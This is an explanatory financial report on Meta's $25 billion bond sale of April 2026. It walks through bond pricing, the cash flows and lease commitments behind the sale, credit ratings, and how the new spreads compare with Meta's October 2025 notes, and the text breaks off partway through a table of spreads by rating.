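# Meta's $25 billion bond sale of April 2026 and the signs of investor fatigue with AI debt

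## What did Meta do on 30 April 2026, and how does a company sell bonds?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, borrowed $25 billion on 30 April 2026 by selling bonds to institutional investors. It had sold $30 billion of bonds six months earlier, in October 2025. Meta is one of the hyperscalers, a small group of companies that run very large data centres. The others are mainly Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The hyperscalers had begun to borrow heavily to pay for the buildings and chips that artificial intelligence (AI) requires. The four biggest planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Meta Looks to Raise as Much as $25 Billion*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from the day of the sale.

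Bloomberg, the financial news agency, reported that investors were showing signs of fatigue after about $300 billion of AI-related borrowing. Whether they were depends on how "fatigue" is defined and on what buyers did that day and in the following months.

### From 29 April to 4 May

Meta published its first-quarter results on Wednesday 29 April. Revenue was $56.3 billion, up 33% from a year earlier. Meta also raised its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) by $10 billion at each end, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Meta (2026) attributed the increase to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data-centre costs for capacity in later years. The company held $81 billion in cash and marketable securities, so it had not run out of money when it came to the bond market.

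At 9:25 the next morning, New York time, MT Newswires' *Meta Commences Six-Part High-Grade US Debt Sale, Seeks Up to $25 Billion* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta wanted to raise between $20 billion and $25 billion, in as many as six parts, through the banks Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. In Reuters' *Meta looks to raise up to $25 billion with bond sale*, Varghese contrasted the sale with the long period in which big technology companies had paid for investment out of their own cash flows.

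Shareholders disliked what they had heard the evening before. Meta's shares had their worst day in six months, and the cost of insuring its debt against default rose to a record, according to HK01's Chinese-language report on the sale, *Meta發250億美元債 投資者漸露疲態 定價風險溢價高於上輪*.

Meta went ahead with the sale anyway. Bloomberg published *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) at 4:35 p.m. in New York. Earlier headlines had described Meta as "looking to" raise up to $25 billion, and it raised the full amount within the day.

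Meta issued the notes and received the money on Monday 4 May. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that American listed companies file after a significant event, lists the final amounts by due date: $3 billion in 2031, $2 billion in 2033, $6 billion in 2036, $4 billion in 2046, $6 billion in 2056 and $4 billion in 2066. Meta does not have to repay $14 billion, more than half of the total, for at least twenty years.

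### A bond in numbers

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that lenders can sell to one another. Suppose a company sells a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 5%. The buyer pays $1,000 and receives $50 a year, usually in two payments of $25 if the bond is American. At the end of the tenth year, when the bond matures, the company pays back the $1,000.

The coupon stays the same for all ten years. The price does not, because the first buyer can sell the bond to somebody else. If lenders now want 6% from this company, nobody will give $1,000 for a claim to $50 a year, and the price drops until the remaining payments earn the new buyer 6%. Right after the sale, with ten payments still to come, that price is

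50/1.06 + 50/1.06² + … + 1,050/1.06¹⁰ ≈ $926.

The 6% is the bond's yield, the yearly return for someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity. Price and yield move in opposite directions.

Part of any bond's yield has little to do with the borrower. Investors can always lend to the US government by buying Treasury bonds, so a company has to offer a higher yield than Treasuries do. The difference is called the spread. If a ten-year Treasury yields 4%, the 5% bond in the example has a spread of one percentage point, or 100 basis points. If the bond's yield then rises to 6% while the Treasury's stays at 4%, the spread has doubled, and lenders have become much more demanding towards this company. If the Treasury's yield has also risen, to 5%, the spread is still 100 basis points and lenders are treating the company as they did before. Banks therefore price a new corporate bond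 as a spread over a Treasury of matching length, as *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) describes.

Meta's longest notes carry a coupon of 6.45%, and HK01 gives their spread as 1.47 percentage points. Roughly five points of the interest therefore match what the US government pays on very long loans, and the remaining point and a half or so is the extra that investors charge for lending to Meta. Any investor fatigue would have to appear in that extra interest.

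Before a bond is priced, agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade the company's debt by how likely they think default is. Debt rated BBB- or Baa3 and above is investment grade, and anything lower is high yield, or junk. Meta's notes are investment grade. Many insurers and funds have rules that limit how much junk they may hold, so investment-grade debt has a much larger pool of buyers. Investment-grade companies rarely default. In the S&P figures that Siani cites for 1981 to 2019, their yearly default rate peaked at 0.42%, in 2002 and again in 2008.

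### How a sale runs

A company that wants to sell securities to the American public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. Large companies do this ahead of time. Meta's registration statement covers debt of no fixed amount, for sale "from time to time", an arrangement that bankers call a shelf. To sell new notes, the company then needs only a short supplement with their terms. Meta dated its supplement 30 April and filed it the next day. The contract with the bondholders, called the indenture, was also largely in place. Meta had signed it in August 2022 with U.S. Bank Trust Company, the trustee that acts for the holders, and added a fifth supplement for the new notes. This preparation made it possible to borrow $25 billion in a single day.

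The company then picks underwriters, the banks that take the notes from the issuer and place them with investors. Citigroup and Morgan Stanley represented the group that sold Meta's notes. Underwriters have two sets of clients with opposite interests. The issuer wants a low spread, while the investors, who trade with the banks all year, want a high one. Siani found that when a bank underwrites its own bonds, the order book is smaller than when it underwrites a comparable bond for someone else. Siani interprets this as a sign that banks give investors a less generous price when they have to pay for it themselves.

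*Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026), a study of 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds from late 2019 to the end of 2023, gives the clearest account of the day of a sale. In the morning the underwriters announce price talk, a first suggestion of the spread. They set this spread high to attract orders and give the sale momentum. *Lifting the veil* (Wang, 2021) found that they start with an even higher spread, and so a lower price, when they are less sure what the bond is worth.

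Investors send in their orders within hours. The total at the opening spread is the peak order book. Once the book is full, the underwriters cut the spread, and some investors reduce or withdraw their orders. The orders that remain at the last spread form the final book. Siani counts four such rounds in a typical day. No money moves during these rounds, so an investor could exaggerate its demand, but the same funds and banks meet again at later sales, which gives investors some reason to be truthful.

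For the average bond in the sample of Hotchkiss and colleagues, the spread started at 159 basis points and ended at 134. The order book peaked at 4.4 times the amount on sale, then shrank by 18.6% before the end. For Meta's 2066 notes, the banks first suggested a spread of up to 180 basis points and finished at 147, a cut of at most 18%, compared with 16% for the average bond. The bargaining over these notes looks ordinary, though they are only one of the six sets Meta sold and have a far longer term than most bonds in the sample.

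Banks want several times more orders than they have bonds. Hotchkiss and colleagues describe the surplus as a buffer against investors who drop out at the last minute and others who sell as soon as trading starts, which can push the price below what everyone else has just paid. The buffer costs the issuer money, because the spread has to be higher than the level at which demand would just match supply. In Siani's data on bonds sold between 2010 and 2020, final orders were regularly two to three times the amount on offer. Almost any investment-grade sale would therefore be expected to draw far more orders than there are bonds, as Meta's did.

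The banks then decide how much each investor gets, a step called allocation. *Institutional Allocations in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Nikolova, Wang and Wu, 2018) estimates, using insurers' transactions from 2002 to 2014, that investors earned $41 billion in first-day profits through allocations. Underwriters favoured investors who supplied useful information during the sale and, more strongly, those who already traded with them. In Europe, the handbook of the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, also allows some preference for long-term investors who have shown real interest and have no history of "flipping", which means selling a new bond at once for a quick gain.

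When bonds are rationed, a fund that expects to receive a third of what it asks for has a reason to ask for three times what it wants. Banks try to remove this excess from the order book, but ICMA's *Pre-sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2016) acknowledges that some may remain even in the final book.

Trading begins almost as soon as the banks have allocated the bonds, before settlement, which for Meta came two business days later. Siani found that investors sell about 20% of an average new issue within a week, after which most of the bonds hardly trade. By the end of the first day, the spread is typically 8 basis points below the one the banks set, so the issuer pays slightly more to borrow than investors in the wider market would have required. The gap is larger in crises, averaging 30 basis points during the Covid crisis of 2020 and reaching 55 in the financial crisis of 2008–09.

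### What Bloomberg reported, and how to check it

Bloomberg's account of the sale changed during the day. In the earlier story, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, Bloomberg said investors had "readily absorbed" the hyperscalers' bonds, even while the conflict in Iran was unsettling markets. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg that demand would probably hold, though buyers were asking for concessions. By late afternoon Bloomberg was reporting "some signs of fatigue". It had evidence for this, as orders had peaked at $96 billion, against around $125 billion for the larger October sale, and nearly all six parts carried higher spreads than in October.

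A second article, from Bloomberg, covered AI debt as a whole. It reported that after $300 billion of borrowing across every part of the credit market, bankers had to work harder to sell such deals and were offering investors more to take them. Lenders were also asking for more protection, and some were turning deals down. One investor had declined a $14 billion offering for an Oracle data centre in Michigan, partly because the borrower could repay the bonds early and refinance at a lower rate once the centre was built.

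The same article also contains the statement "There's still appetite for those deals." John Servidea, who co-heads investment-grade debt capital markets at JPMorgan Chase, spoke of really good demand for data-centre debt. Robert Tipp, head of global bonds at the fund manager PGIM Fixed Income, expected the companies to "have to pay up to borrow". The article's overall claim is fairly modest, that investors were still buying but had started to bargain. Meta sold all the bonds it had hoped to that day, so "fatigue" here does not mean that bonds went unsold.

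Investor fatigue means that buyers are becoming less willing to take more of one kind of debt on the old terms. Orders can still be large if the terms have changed. Fatigue should have measurable signs, such as fewer orders, higher spreads, or more protection for lenders.

Orders are the easiest of these to misread. A smaller sale normally attracts fewer orders, so sales are better compared by their cover ratio, which is orders divided by the amount sold. Peak order books are comparable only with other peak books, because the average book loses almost a fifth of its orders before the sale ends. Even then, a high ratio may only mean that the price was generous, so an order book means little unless the spread is also known. In April 2020 the retailer Nordstrom, with all its stores shut by the pandemic, sold $600 million of bonds and drew $6 billion of orders, a cover ratio of ten. To attract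 wary lenders, it had to offer a yield of 8.75%, its highest since before the 2008 crisis. The spread fell by more than 100 basis points on the first day of trading, which Siani takes as a sign that the underwriters had priced the bonds too low.

Spreads are better evidence if one compares notes of the same length from the same borrower and allows for how other companies' spreads changed in between. Even then, they do not show why a spread changed. On 30 April, the day after Meta raised its spending forecast, its shares fell and the cost of insuring its debt rose. A higher spread could therefore reflect worry about Meta alone rather than fatigue with AI debt in general, and it would be hard to tell the two apart from a single sale.

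Protection for lenders is the hardest to put a number on. Bloomberg listed repayment of principal in instalments (amortisation), ceilings on building costs, and backstops, in which a stronger company such as Google promises to cover a data centre's rent if the tenant defaults. Backstops were most common in junk bonds. Its examples all came from data-centre financing and none from Meta's notes, so this part of the case for fatigue concerns other borrowers. Many money managers told Bloomberg there was no settled convention for how much yield a given protection is worth. A lender who accepts a lower spread in exchange for earlier repayment may be no keener on the debt than before.

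## Why did Meta borrow with $81 billion in hand, and could it afford the debt?

On 30 April 2026 Meta had enough cash to last until the end of the year without selling bonds, but its spending was about to exceed the cash its business brought in. Covering the gap from savings would have used between a third and just over half of the $81 billion by December, and Meta expected to keep spending heavily after that. The interest on $25 billion was small for a company of its size. Its other commitments were much larger, above all the rent on data centres that were not yet ready for use.

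### What Meta earned and what it planned to spend

In the first quarter of 2026, Meta's operations generated $32.2 billion in cash. The company spent $19.8 billion on capital expenditure (capex). Meta includes principal payments on finance leases in that figure, since these leases work much like buying equipment in instalments. The remaining $12.4 billion was its free cash flow.

Dividends took $1.3 billion of that, and another $4.4 billion went on taxes for employees whom Meta pays partly in shares. Meta holds back some of their shares and pays the tax authorities in cash instead. That left $6.6 billion. Meta had also stopped buying back its own shares, on which it had spent $12.8 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

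A company with $6.6 billion to spare every three months has little need of bonds. Meta, however, was forecasting capex of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year, and had so far spent less than a sixth of it. That left $105 billion to $125 billion for the other three quarters, or $35 billion to $42 billion in each. Suppose operations had gone on producing $32.2 billion a quarter, with dividends and share-award taxes steady at $5.8 billion. At the bottom of the forecast range, the shortfall by the end of December would have been

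3 × (35.1 + 5.8 − 32.2) ≈ $26 billion,

and at the top

3 × (41.7 + 5.8 − 32.2) ≈ $46 billion.

Rallies' *Meta lifts 2026 CapEx guidance to $125-145B, JPMorgan cuts target to $725* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's analysts responded to the first-quarter results by forecasting free cash flow of minus $4 billion for 2026 and minus $24 billion for 2027. The $25 billion bond sale roughly matched the forecast shortfall for 2027.

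Meta could still have cut back. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to the first-quarter accounts, lists $237.7 billion of contracts that the company could not cancel, mostly for computing capacity rented from cloud companies and for servers, networks and data centres. About $42 billion of this fell due in the rest of 2026, well under half of the capex still planned. But Meta was speeding up, and signed roughly $24 billion of further contracts in April alone.

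The next two quarters went much as the arithmetic suggested, though the spending came somewhat later in the year.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Cash and securities at the end | 81.2 | 90.3 | 82.5 |
| Long-term debt at the end | 58.7 | 83.7 | 80.9 |

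Meta's free cash flow fell 91% from a year earlier to $784 million in the second quarter. Paul and Singh (2026), in *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending*, noted that Alphabet had reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow a week before. In October, Meta (2026) reported a third-quarter free cash flow deficit of $2.12 billion. It also raised the low end of its capex forecast to $135 billion and kept the high end at $145 billion. Since it had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, it had $49 billion to $59 billion left to spend in the last three months of the year, far more than its operations had brought in during any quarter so far.

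Meta received $24.9 billion from the sale after costs and finished June with $90.3 billion in hand (Meta, 2026). Without the bonds it would have had about $65 billion, $16 billion less than three months earlier, even though free cash flow was slightly positive. The largest cause of that drop was a transfer of $6.1 billion into restricted accounts, which Meta cannot draw on freely and does not count in its headline cash figure. In the first quarter it had also reclassified $5 billion of money market funds as restricted under a multi-year purchase agreement. Free cash flow therefore excludes part of the cost of the building programme.

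### From no bonds to $59 billion

Meta was new to the bond market. It had no reported debt when Moody's (2022) first rated it in August 2022. It sold its first bonds soon afterwards, raising $10 billion in four parts due between 2027 and 2062, according to *Meta Platforms debut $10 billion senior notes offering*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised on the sale. Its next sale, in May 2023, raised $8.5 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Meta Platforms $8.5 billion senior notes offering*. Stock Analysis' data page *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* records a further $10.4 billion in 2024 and $29.9 billion in 2025. The October 2025 sale thus doubled Meta's debt, and the April 2026 sale added more than 40% to the new total.

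From 2022 to 2024, Meta had little need to borrow for investment. It borrowed about $29 billion in those years and spent about $102 billion on share buybacks and taxes for share awards, which the data page appears to combine. It could have avoided issuing bonds by buying back fewer shares. It spent another $26 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

Meta's cash and securities had fallen to $44.5 billion by 30 September 2025 (Meta, 2025). Three months later it had $81.6 billion, and the October bonds accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. So a good part of the $81 billion that made the April sale look unnecessary was borrowed. Meta's cash and securities exceeded its bonds by $22 billion in March 2026 and by less than $7 billion in June.

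By the end of September, Meta's bonds exceeded its cash and securities by about $1 billion, if its notes due in 2027 are counted. Reuters (2026) reported long-term debt of $80.9 billion, down $2.7 billion since June, but Meta had probably not repaid any debt. The notes, issued in 2022, amount to $2.75 billion, and a company stops classifying debt as long-term once it is due within a year.

### Was the money for AI?

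A Reuters story on the April sale, carried by the American radio station WTAQ (2026), described Meta as one of several companies increasingly using debt to fund their AI ambitions. Davis Polk gave a broader purpose for Meta's 2022 and 2023 bond sales, saying the company intended to use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", which might include capital expenditure, buybacks, acquisitions or investments. Such broad wording lets the company spend the money on nearly anything, and cash from bondholders mixes with cash from advertisers anyway.

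Meta's use of its cash is a better guide. Its holdings of marketable securities grew by $17 billion in the second quarter, so most of the borrowed money, or an equal amount, was invested in other issuers' debt at the end of June. Over the second and third quarters, Meta spent $66 billion on capex. It bought back no shares in the second quarter, and dividends were the only payment to shareholders it listed for the third. The press description therefore fits 2026 reasonably well, though it would have fitted the bonds of 2022 to 2024 badly, because Meta was then returning far more to shareholders than it borrowed.

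"AI" is a loose label for this spending. Meta's data centres also run Facebook, Instagram and the systems that select which advertisements people see, and the cash flow figures don't separate the cost of that work from the cost of training new AI models.

### Cash, bonds, shares or leases

If Meta had spent its savings instead of borrowing, its first-quarter figures suggest it would have had $35 billion to $55 billion left at the end of 2026. But it had lawsuits to consider as well as data centres. Meta disclosed in its first-quarter accounts that New Mexico's attorney general planned to seek up to $62.85 billion in penalties in a trial due to begin in September. That was more than three-quarters of its cash and securities. Meta also faced several upcoming trials over harm to young users.

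These risks proved expensive. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18.6 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. In the New Mexico case a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, and Meta said it would appeal, according to the German-language report *Meta-Aktie tiefer* (2026). It is only an inference that the lawsuits influenced the April sale, but they gave Meta a good reason to keep a large reserve and borrow while lenders were willing.

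Meta told analysts that it had raised the share of debt in its funding to lower its average cost of capital, and that it favoured long-dated borrowing for long-lived assets, according to Longport's summary of the call (2026). A year earlier, in July 2025, Benzinga's *Meta CFO Susan Li Says Company May Tap External Financing* (2025) reported that Li expected Meta to pay for a large share of its 2026 investment itself, while looking to outside partners for some of the rest.

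In standard corporate finance, debt is cheaper than equity because a company must pay its lenders before its shareholders, so lenders accept a lower return. If shareholders expect 10% a year and lenders 5%, a company that raises nine-tenths of its money from shareholders and one-tenth from lenders pays 9.5% on average instead of 10%. The real saving is smaller, because shareholders bear more risk as debt grows and expect a higher return. It comes largely from tax, since a company can usually deduct interest but not dividends.

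The argument about long-lived assets is only partly convincing. A building or a power connection may well be in use in 2056, but the chips inside the building become outdated within years, and the last of Meta's April bonds comes due four decades after the sale. Meta had also attributed its higher spending forecast mainly to component prices, so much of the extra money was going to the equipment that wears out first.

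Meta would not have had to repay money raised by selling shares, but late April was a bad time to sell them. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares fell by nearly 9% on the day of the bond sale. After such a fall, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Selling shares would also have made six months of heavy buybacks in early 2025 look like a mistake. Meta later turned to share sales in the autumn, when its finances were tighter.

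Meta could also lease, and was already doing so on a far larger scale than it was using bonds. At the end of March it had signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for terms of up to 30 years. The landlord or its lenders fund construction, and Meta pays rent once the site is ready. In January Meta had named a new president, Dina Powell McCormick, to lead its work with governments and "strategic capital partners" on more long-term capacity (Meta, 2026). It had also helped set up a joint venture that sold its own bonds to build a data centre in Louisiana.

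Meta could clearly afford the interest on the April bonds. Even if all $25 billion had carried the 6.45% coupon of the longest notes, the yearly interest would have been $1.6 billion, about 5% of the cash that operations produced in a single quarter. The first repayment, of $3 billion, is not due until 2031.

### How the agencies rated Meta in the spring

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) both regarded Meta as a very safe borrower. Credit Flow Research lists the April notes at Aa3 from Moody's and AA- from S&P, which are equivalent grades and the fourth-highest on each agency's scale. Moody's had started one grade lower, at A1, in 2022. Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2023) for the second bond sale still listed A1 from Moody's, though S&P's rating was already AA-.

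Neither Moody's nor S&P expected Meta to generate much free cash flow. Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)* (2026) summarises Moody's reasons for confirming the rating in February. Moody's forecast revenue growth of more than 20% in 2026 and 18% in 2027, roughly double the growth of digital advertising as a whole, but "limited to no free cash flow" for two years. It relied on the strength of the advertising business and Meta's ample cash, and gave the rating a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change the rating soon. S&P also kept a stable outlook when it rated the April notes, because it expected Meta's leverage to stay for at least two years "well below" the level that would lead to a downgrade.

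Leverage here means debt divided by a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, but the agencies calculate it differently. Moody's used gross leverage in 2022, which counts all debt and ignores cash, and assumed that Meta would keep the ratio between 0.5 and 1.0. S&P put Meta's leverage at only about 0.1 for 2025, so it must have deducted cash. At the end of that year Meta had $58.7 billion of bonds and $25.2 billion of operating-lease liabilities, a total of $83.9 billion. Without deducting cash, a ratio of 0.1 would require earnings of $839 billion, over four times Meta's revenue. Subtracting its $81.6 billion of cash and securities leaves only about $2 billion of debt.

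The $25 billion sale in April raised Meta's gross leverage immediately, but a measure that deducts cash would not rise until Meta spent the money. This helps to explain how S&P could rate such a large addition to Meta's debt without alarm. S&P's judgement depended on how much Meta would go on to spend.

At least one group of analysts outside the rating agencies also worried about Meta in particular. MNI's credit note *AI Spending Discourse* concluded that the five big spenders on AI could go on borrowing for capex at their existing ratings, but that Meta's heavy investment and payments to shareholders, along with possible acquisitions, could weaken its credit.

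### How a lease becomes debt

A company that signs a lease on an unfinished data centre does not yet owe rent. As BTW Media explains, the future payments stay off the balance sheet until the site is available to the tenant and the lease passes certain accounting tests. Until then, they appear only in the notes. When the lease begins, the company records a liability equal to the present value of the rent. Moody's said in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that it would add the hyperscalers' leases to its own measures of their debt as the leases began.

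Present value is smaller than the sum of the payments, because money due in the future is worth less today. Take a lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years. The notes to the accounts would show a commitment of $20 billion. Discounted at 5% a year, the liability on the first day would be

1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05²⁰ ≈ $12.5 billion.

On S&P's measure, a lease raises leverage by that amount because the company gets the use of a building but no cash to offset the debt. This is the main difference from a bond, which brings in cash that offsets the new debt until the company spends it.

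Meta's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $35.3 billion in March 2025 to $58.1 billion in September 2025, according to the data site OpenCapital. They more than tripled to $182.9 billion in the next six months and reached about $279 billion by June 2026. In September they passed $355 billion, according to *Miliarde de dolari și un pariu riscant* (2026), the Romanian news agency Mediafax's account of S&P's October decision. Part of the increase after June came from about $68 billion of data-centre leases that Meta signed in July, for terms of 18 to 20 years. Meta's other contracts were growing too. The Business Times' *Meta's rating outlook cut to negative by S&P on AI spending* (2026) put all of Meta's future spending commitments at more than $800 billion in October, with almost half in leases that had not begun.

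The $25 billion of bonds is a modest addition to numbers of this size. Investors bought the notes in April, and over the next six months Meta's leases that had not yet started nearly doubled.

### Why S&P changed its outlook in October

On 30 October S&P moved the outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative but kept the rating at AA-. A negative outlook means a downgrade is possible within about two years, though S&P was not preparing one at the time.

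S&P said it could lower Meta's rating if it expected leverage to stay above 1.0, the main test, and free cash flow to remain negative beyond 2028. It thought leverage could rise above 1.0 as early as 2027. To restore the stable outlook, S&P would need to expect leverage below 1.0 and be confident that free cash flow would turn positive in 2028. In April, it had seen no such risk for at least two years.

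S&P now expected higher capex, of about $140 billion in 2026, more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028, and was less confident than before that Meta would restrain its spending. It also judged that Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to earn money from AI. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to outside customers, so new data centres bring them revenue directly. Meta uses its data centres mainly to improve advertising and build products such as its Muse assistant, although it was working on plans for a cloud business.

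News reports disagree about the cash deficits that S&P forecast. Reuters gave $39 billion for 2026 and $71 billion for 2027. Mediafax gave $22 billion for 2026, $71 billion for 2027 and $39 billion for 2028. Meta's accounts make the Mediafax version much more likely, and Reuters probably attached the 2028 forecast to 2026. Meta's free cash flow for the year was positive by $11 billion at the end of September, so a full-year deficit of $39 billion would require a shortfall of $50 billion in the last quarter. S&P's forecast for the year implies capex of $54 billion in that quarter, so operations would have to bring in only about $4 billion, after more than $31 billion in every earlier quarter. A deficit of $22 billion would require about $21 billion from operations, which is still low, but payments under the legal settlement could explain it. S&P's definition of free cash flow differs from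 Meta's, but the difference is unlikely to be anywhere near large enough to make the $39 billion figure plausible.

According to Reuters, S&P attributed the expected rise in leverage from 0.1 primarily to Meta's decision to lease data-centre capacity instead of issuing debt. A rough calculation supports this. Meta's operating income and depreciation came to $54 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $108 billion a year, so leverage of 1.0 would mean roughly that much debt after deducting cash. The deficits forecast for 2026 and 2027 add up to $93 billion, but the $97.5 billion of shares that Meta planned to sell would roughly cover them, so most of the added debt would have to come from leases. If discounting reduced the whole $355 billion of leases in the same proportion as in the 20-year example, they would add about $220 billion of debt, or twice the $108 billion. The ratio need not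 rise that far, because the leases will start over a period of years and Meta's earnings should grow in the meantime, but it could pass 1.0 without many of them starting.

S&P was uneasy about the other hyperscalers too, though less so than about Meta. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for all six of the largest hyperscalers, among which it counted SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. It generally assumed that revenue growth would speed up and capex growth would slow in 2028. It also warned that joint ventures and residual value guarantees (a tenant's promise to cover the loss if a building ends up worth less than agreed) were making companies' credit harder to analyse.

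Meta spokesman Kamran Mumtaz said the company "respectfully" disagreed with S&P about its ability to make money from AI and saw significant opportunities ahead. Its third-quarter results, published in October, gave this some support. Revenue was 26% higher than a year before, and Meta credited AI with better recommendations and more efficient advertising. Costs rose faster, by 68%, or by 36% without the $9.9 billion legal charge. The results did not settle whether the extra revenue from AI would exceed the extra costs within the next few years. S&P doubted that it would, though it had not denied that AI was helping Meta sell advertisements.

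The immediate risk to bondholders was limited. A one-step downgrade by S&P would put Meta at A+, still five steps above Oracle, which S&P had cut earlier in the year to BBB-, the last grade before junk. The longer-term forecast matters more to anyone deciding whether to buy Meta's next bonds, because S&P expected the company to cover its entire 2028 shortfall with debt.

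## What did the money cost, and how much more than in October 2025?

The April notes cost Meta about $1.43 billion a year in interest, an average rate of 5.7%, compared with 5.1% on the October notes. More than half of the difference came from higher Treasury yields, which affected every company borrowing in dollars. The rest, about $57 million a year, came from wider spreads. Meta can easily afford that, but most of it came from the three longest notes, when other companies' long-term spreads had hardly moved.

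### The two term sheets

On the day of a bond sale, a company files a pricing term sheet that sets out the final terms. Meta's two sales are unusually easy to compare because both offered notes of five, seven, ten, twenty, thirty and forty years through Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, with the same credit ratings. Both also came the day after quarterly results that had worried investors. In October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Plans To Raise $25 Billion Through Bond Sale*, analysts cut their ratings and price targets for Meta on the morning of the sale because of the costs it forecast for 2026.

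The table compares the terms Meta filed on 30 October 2025 with the amounts and spreads of 30 April 2026. Spreads are in basis points.

| Length | October amount | October coupon | October Treasury yield | October yield | October spread | April amount | April spread | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $4.0bn | 4.200% | 3.726% | 4.226% | 50 | $3bn | 53 | +3 |
| 7 years | $4.0bn | 4.600% | 3.901% | 4.601% | 70 | $2bn | 68 | −2 |
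| 10 years | $6.5bn | 4.875% | 4.097% | 4.877% | 78 | $6bn | 90 | +12 |
| 20 years | $4.5bn | 5.500% | 4.635% | 5.515% | 88 | $4bn | 122 | +34 |
| 30 years | $6.5bn | 5.625% | 4.657% | 5.637% | 98 | $6bn | 132 | +34 |
| 40 years | $4.5bn | 5.750% | 4.657% | 5.757% | 110 | $4bn | 147 | +37 |

In each row, the October Treasury yield and the October spread add up to the October yield. The yield is slightly higher than the coupon because Meta sold the notes just below face value. Buyers of the forty-year note paid $99.888 for each $100. The US government does not issue forty-year bonds, so the banks measured both the thirty- and forty-year notes against the same Treasury bond, due in 2055. The two notes therefore share a Treasury yield.

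Five of the six spreads rose, which fits Bloomberg's description of "nearly all", but the changes were very uneven. The spread on the five-year note, due in 2031, barely moved. The seven-year spread fell slightly, though Meta sold only half as much of that note as in October, and a smaller amount is easier to sell. The gap between the five-year and forty-year spreads widened from 60 basis points in October to 94 in April, as lenders demanded much more compensation for lending to Meta until 2066.

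### How much of the rise came from Treasuries

The coupon on the forty-year note rose 70 basis points, from 5.75% to 6.45%. The wider spread accounts for 37 of them and the higher Treasury yield for the other 33. If the banks again priced the thirty-year note against the same Treasury bond as the forty-year note, it yielded about 6.30% in April, up from 5.64%, and the spread and the Treasury yield each account for about half of that rise too.

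The same split can be made for the whole sale. At October's coupons, the amounts Meta sold in April would have cost it $1.30 billion a year, roughly $130 million less than it is paying. One basis point on $1 billion comes to $100,000 a year, so multiplying each amount in billions by its change in spread gives the part due to spreads:

(3 × 3 − 2 × 2 + 6 × 12 + 4 × 34 + 6 × 34 + 4 × 37) × $100,000 ≈ $57 million.

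The remaining $75 million or so came from Treasuries. The three longest notes account for $49 million of the $57 million but only 56% of the money borrowed.

Higher Treasury yields accounted for most of the increase in Meta's borrowing costs on the shorter notes. The totals imply that the Treasury yields behind the five-, seven- and ten-year notes had risen by about 25 basis points on average, while Meta's spreads on those notes had risen by only 7 basis points, weighted by amount.

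Treasury yields had risen for reasons that had little to do with Meta. MNI's *US Credit Weekly* (2026) attributed that week's rise to the dispute between the United States and Iran, which kept energy prices high, and to signs that the Federal Reserve was becoming less willing to cut rates. The thirty-year Treasury yield passed 5% during the week. On 29 April the Federal Reserve left its main rate at 3.50% to 3.75% and noted that inflation remained elevated, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dashboard* (2026).

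Coupons can be misleading on their own, as an earlier sale shows. In August 2024 Meta sold forty-year notes with a coupon of 5.55% and a spread of 130 basis points, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*. The October 2025 notes had a higher coupon, even though lenders accepted a spread 20 basis points lower as compensation for lending to Meta.

The April spreads also look less dramatic when compared with the 2024 sale. Meta's thirty-year spread over Treasuries was 115 basis points in August 2024, 98 in October 2025 and 132 in April 2026. Half of the rise after October therefore reversed the earlier fall, and the same is roughly true of the forty-year note. The seven-year spread was 2 points lower in April 2026 than in August 2024. October 2025 was a very good time for Meta to borrow, and any later sale was likely to look expensive in comparison.

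### What other companies were paying

Meta's spreads widened between October and April, while the average spread on American investment-grade bonds barely changed, so a general rise in spreads does not explain the increase. The average was 77 basis points on 30 October, according to YCharts' *US Corporate Master Option-Adjusted Spread* (2025), a data page. Payden & Rygel's *Week Ending* (2026), a note from an asset manager, gives 78 for 30 April. The two figures may come from different indices, so a difference of a point or two is not meaningful, but a general rise of 30 points would be obvious.

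Meta's long notes became more expensive, but averages for the whole market include many short bonds, so the average for long bonds is a closer comparison. *IG Fixed Income Recap*, a monthly review from the asset manager AAM, shows an average spread on the longest investment-grade bonds of between 96 and 98 basis points at the end of October (Henderson, 2025) and about 95 in the April edition (Henderson, 2026). Meta therefore paid almost exactly the average on its thirty-year note in October, at 98 basis points, and 37 basis points more than the average in April.

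Meta's credit rating is much better than that of the average company in these indices. S&P Dow Jones Indices breaks down spreads on 30 April by rating and length:

| Remaining length | AA-rated bonds | A-rated bonds | BBB-rated bonds | Meta's new notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
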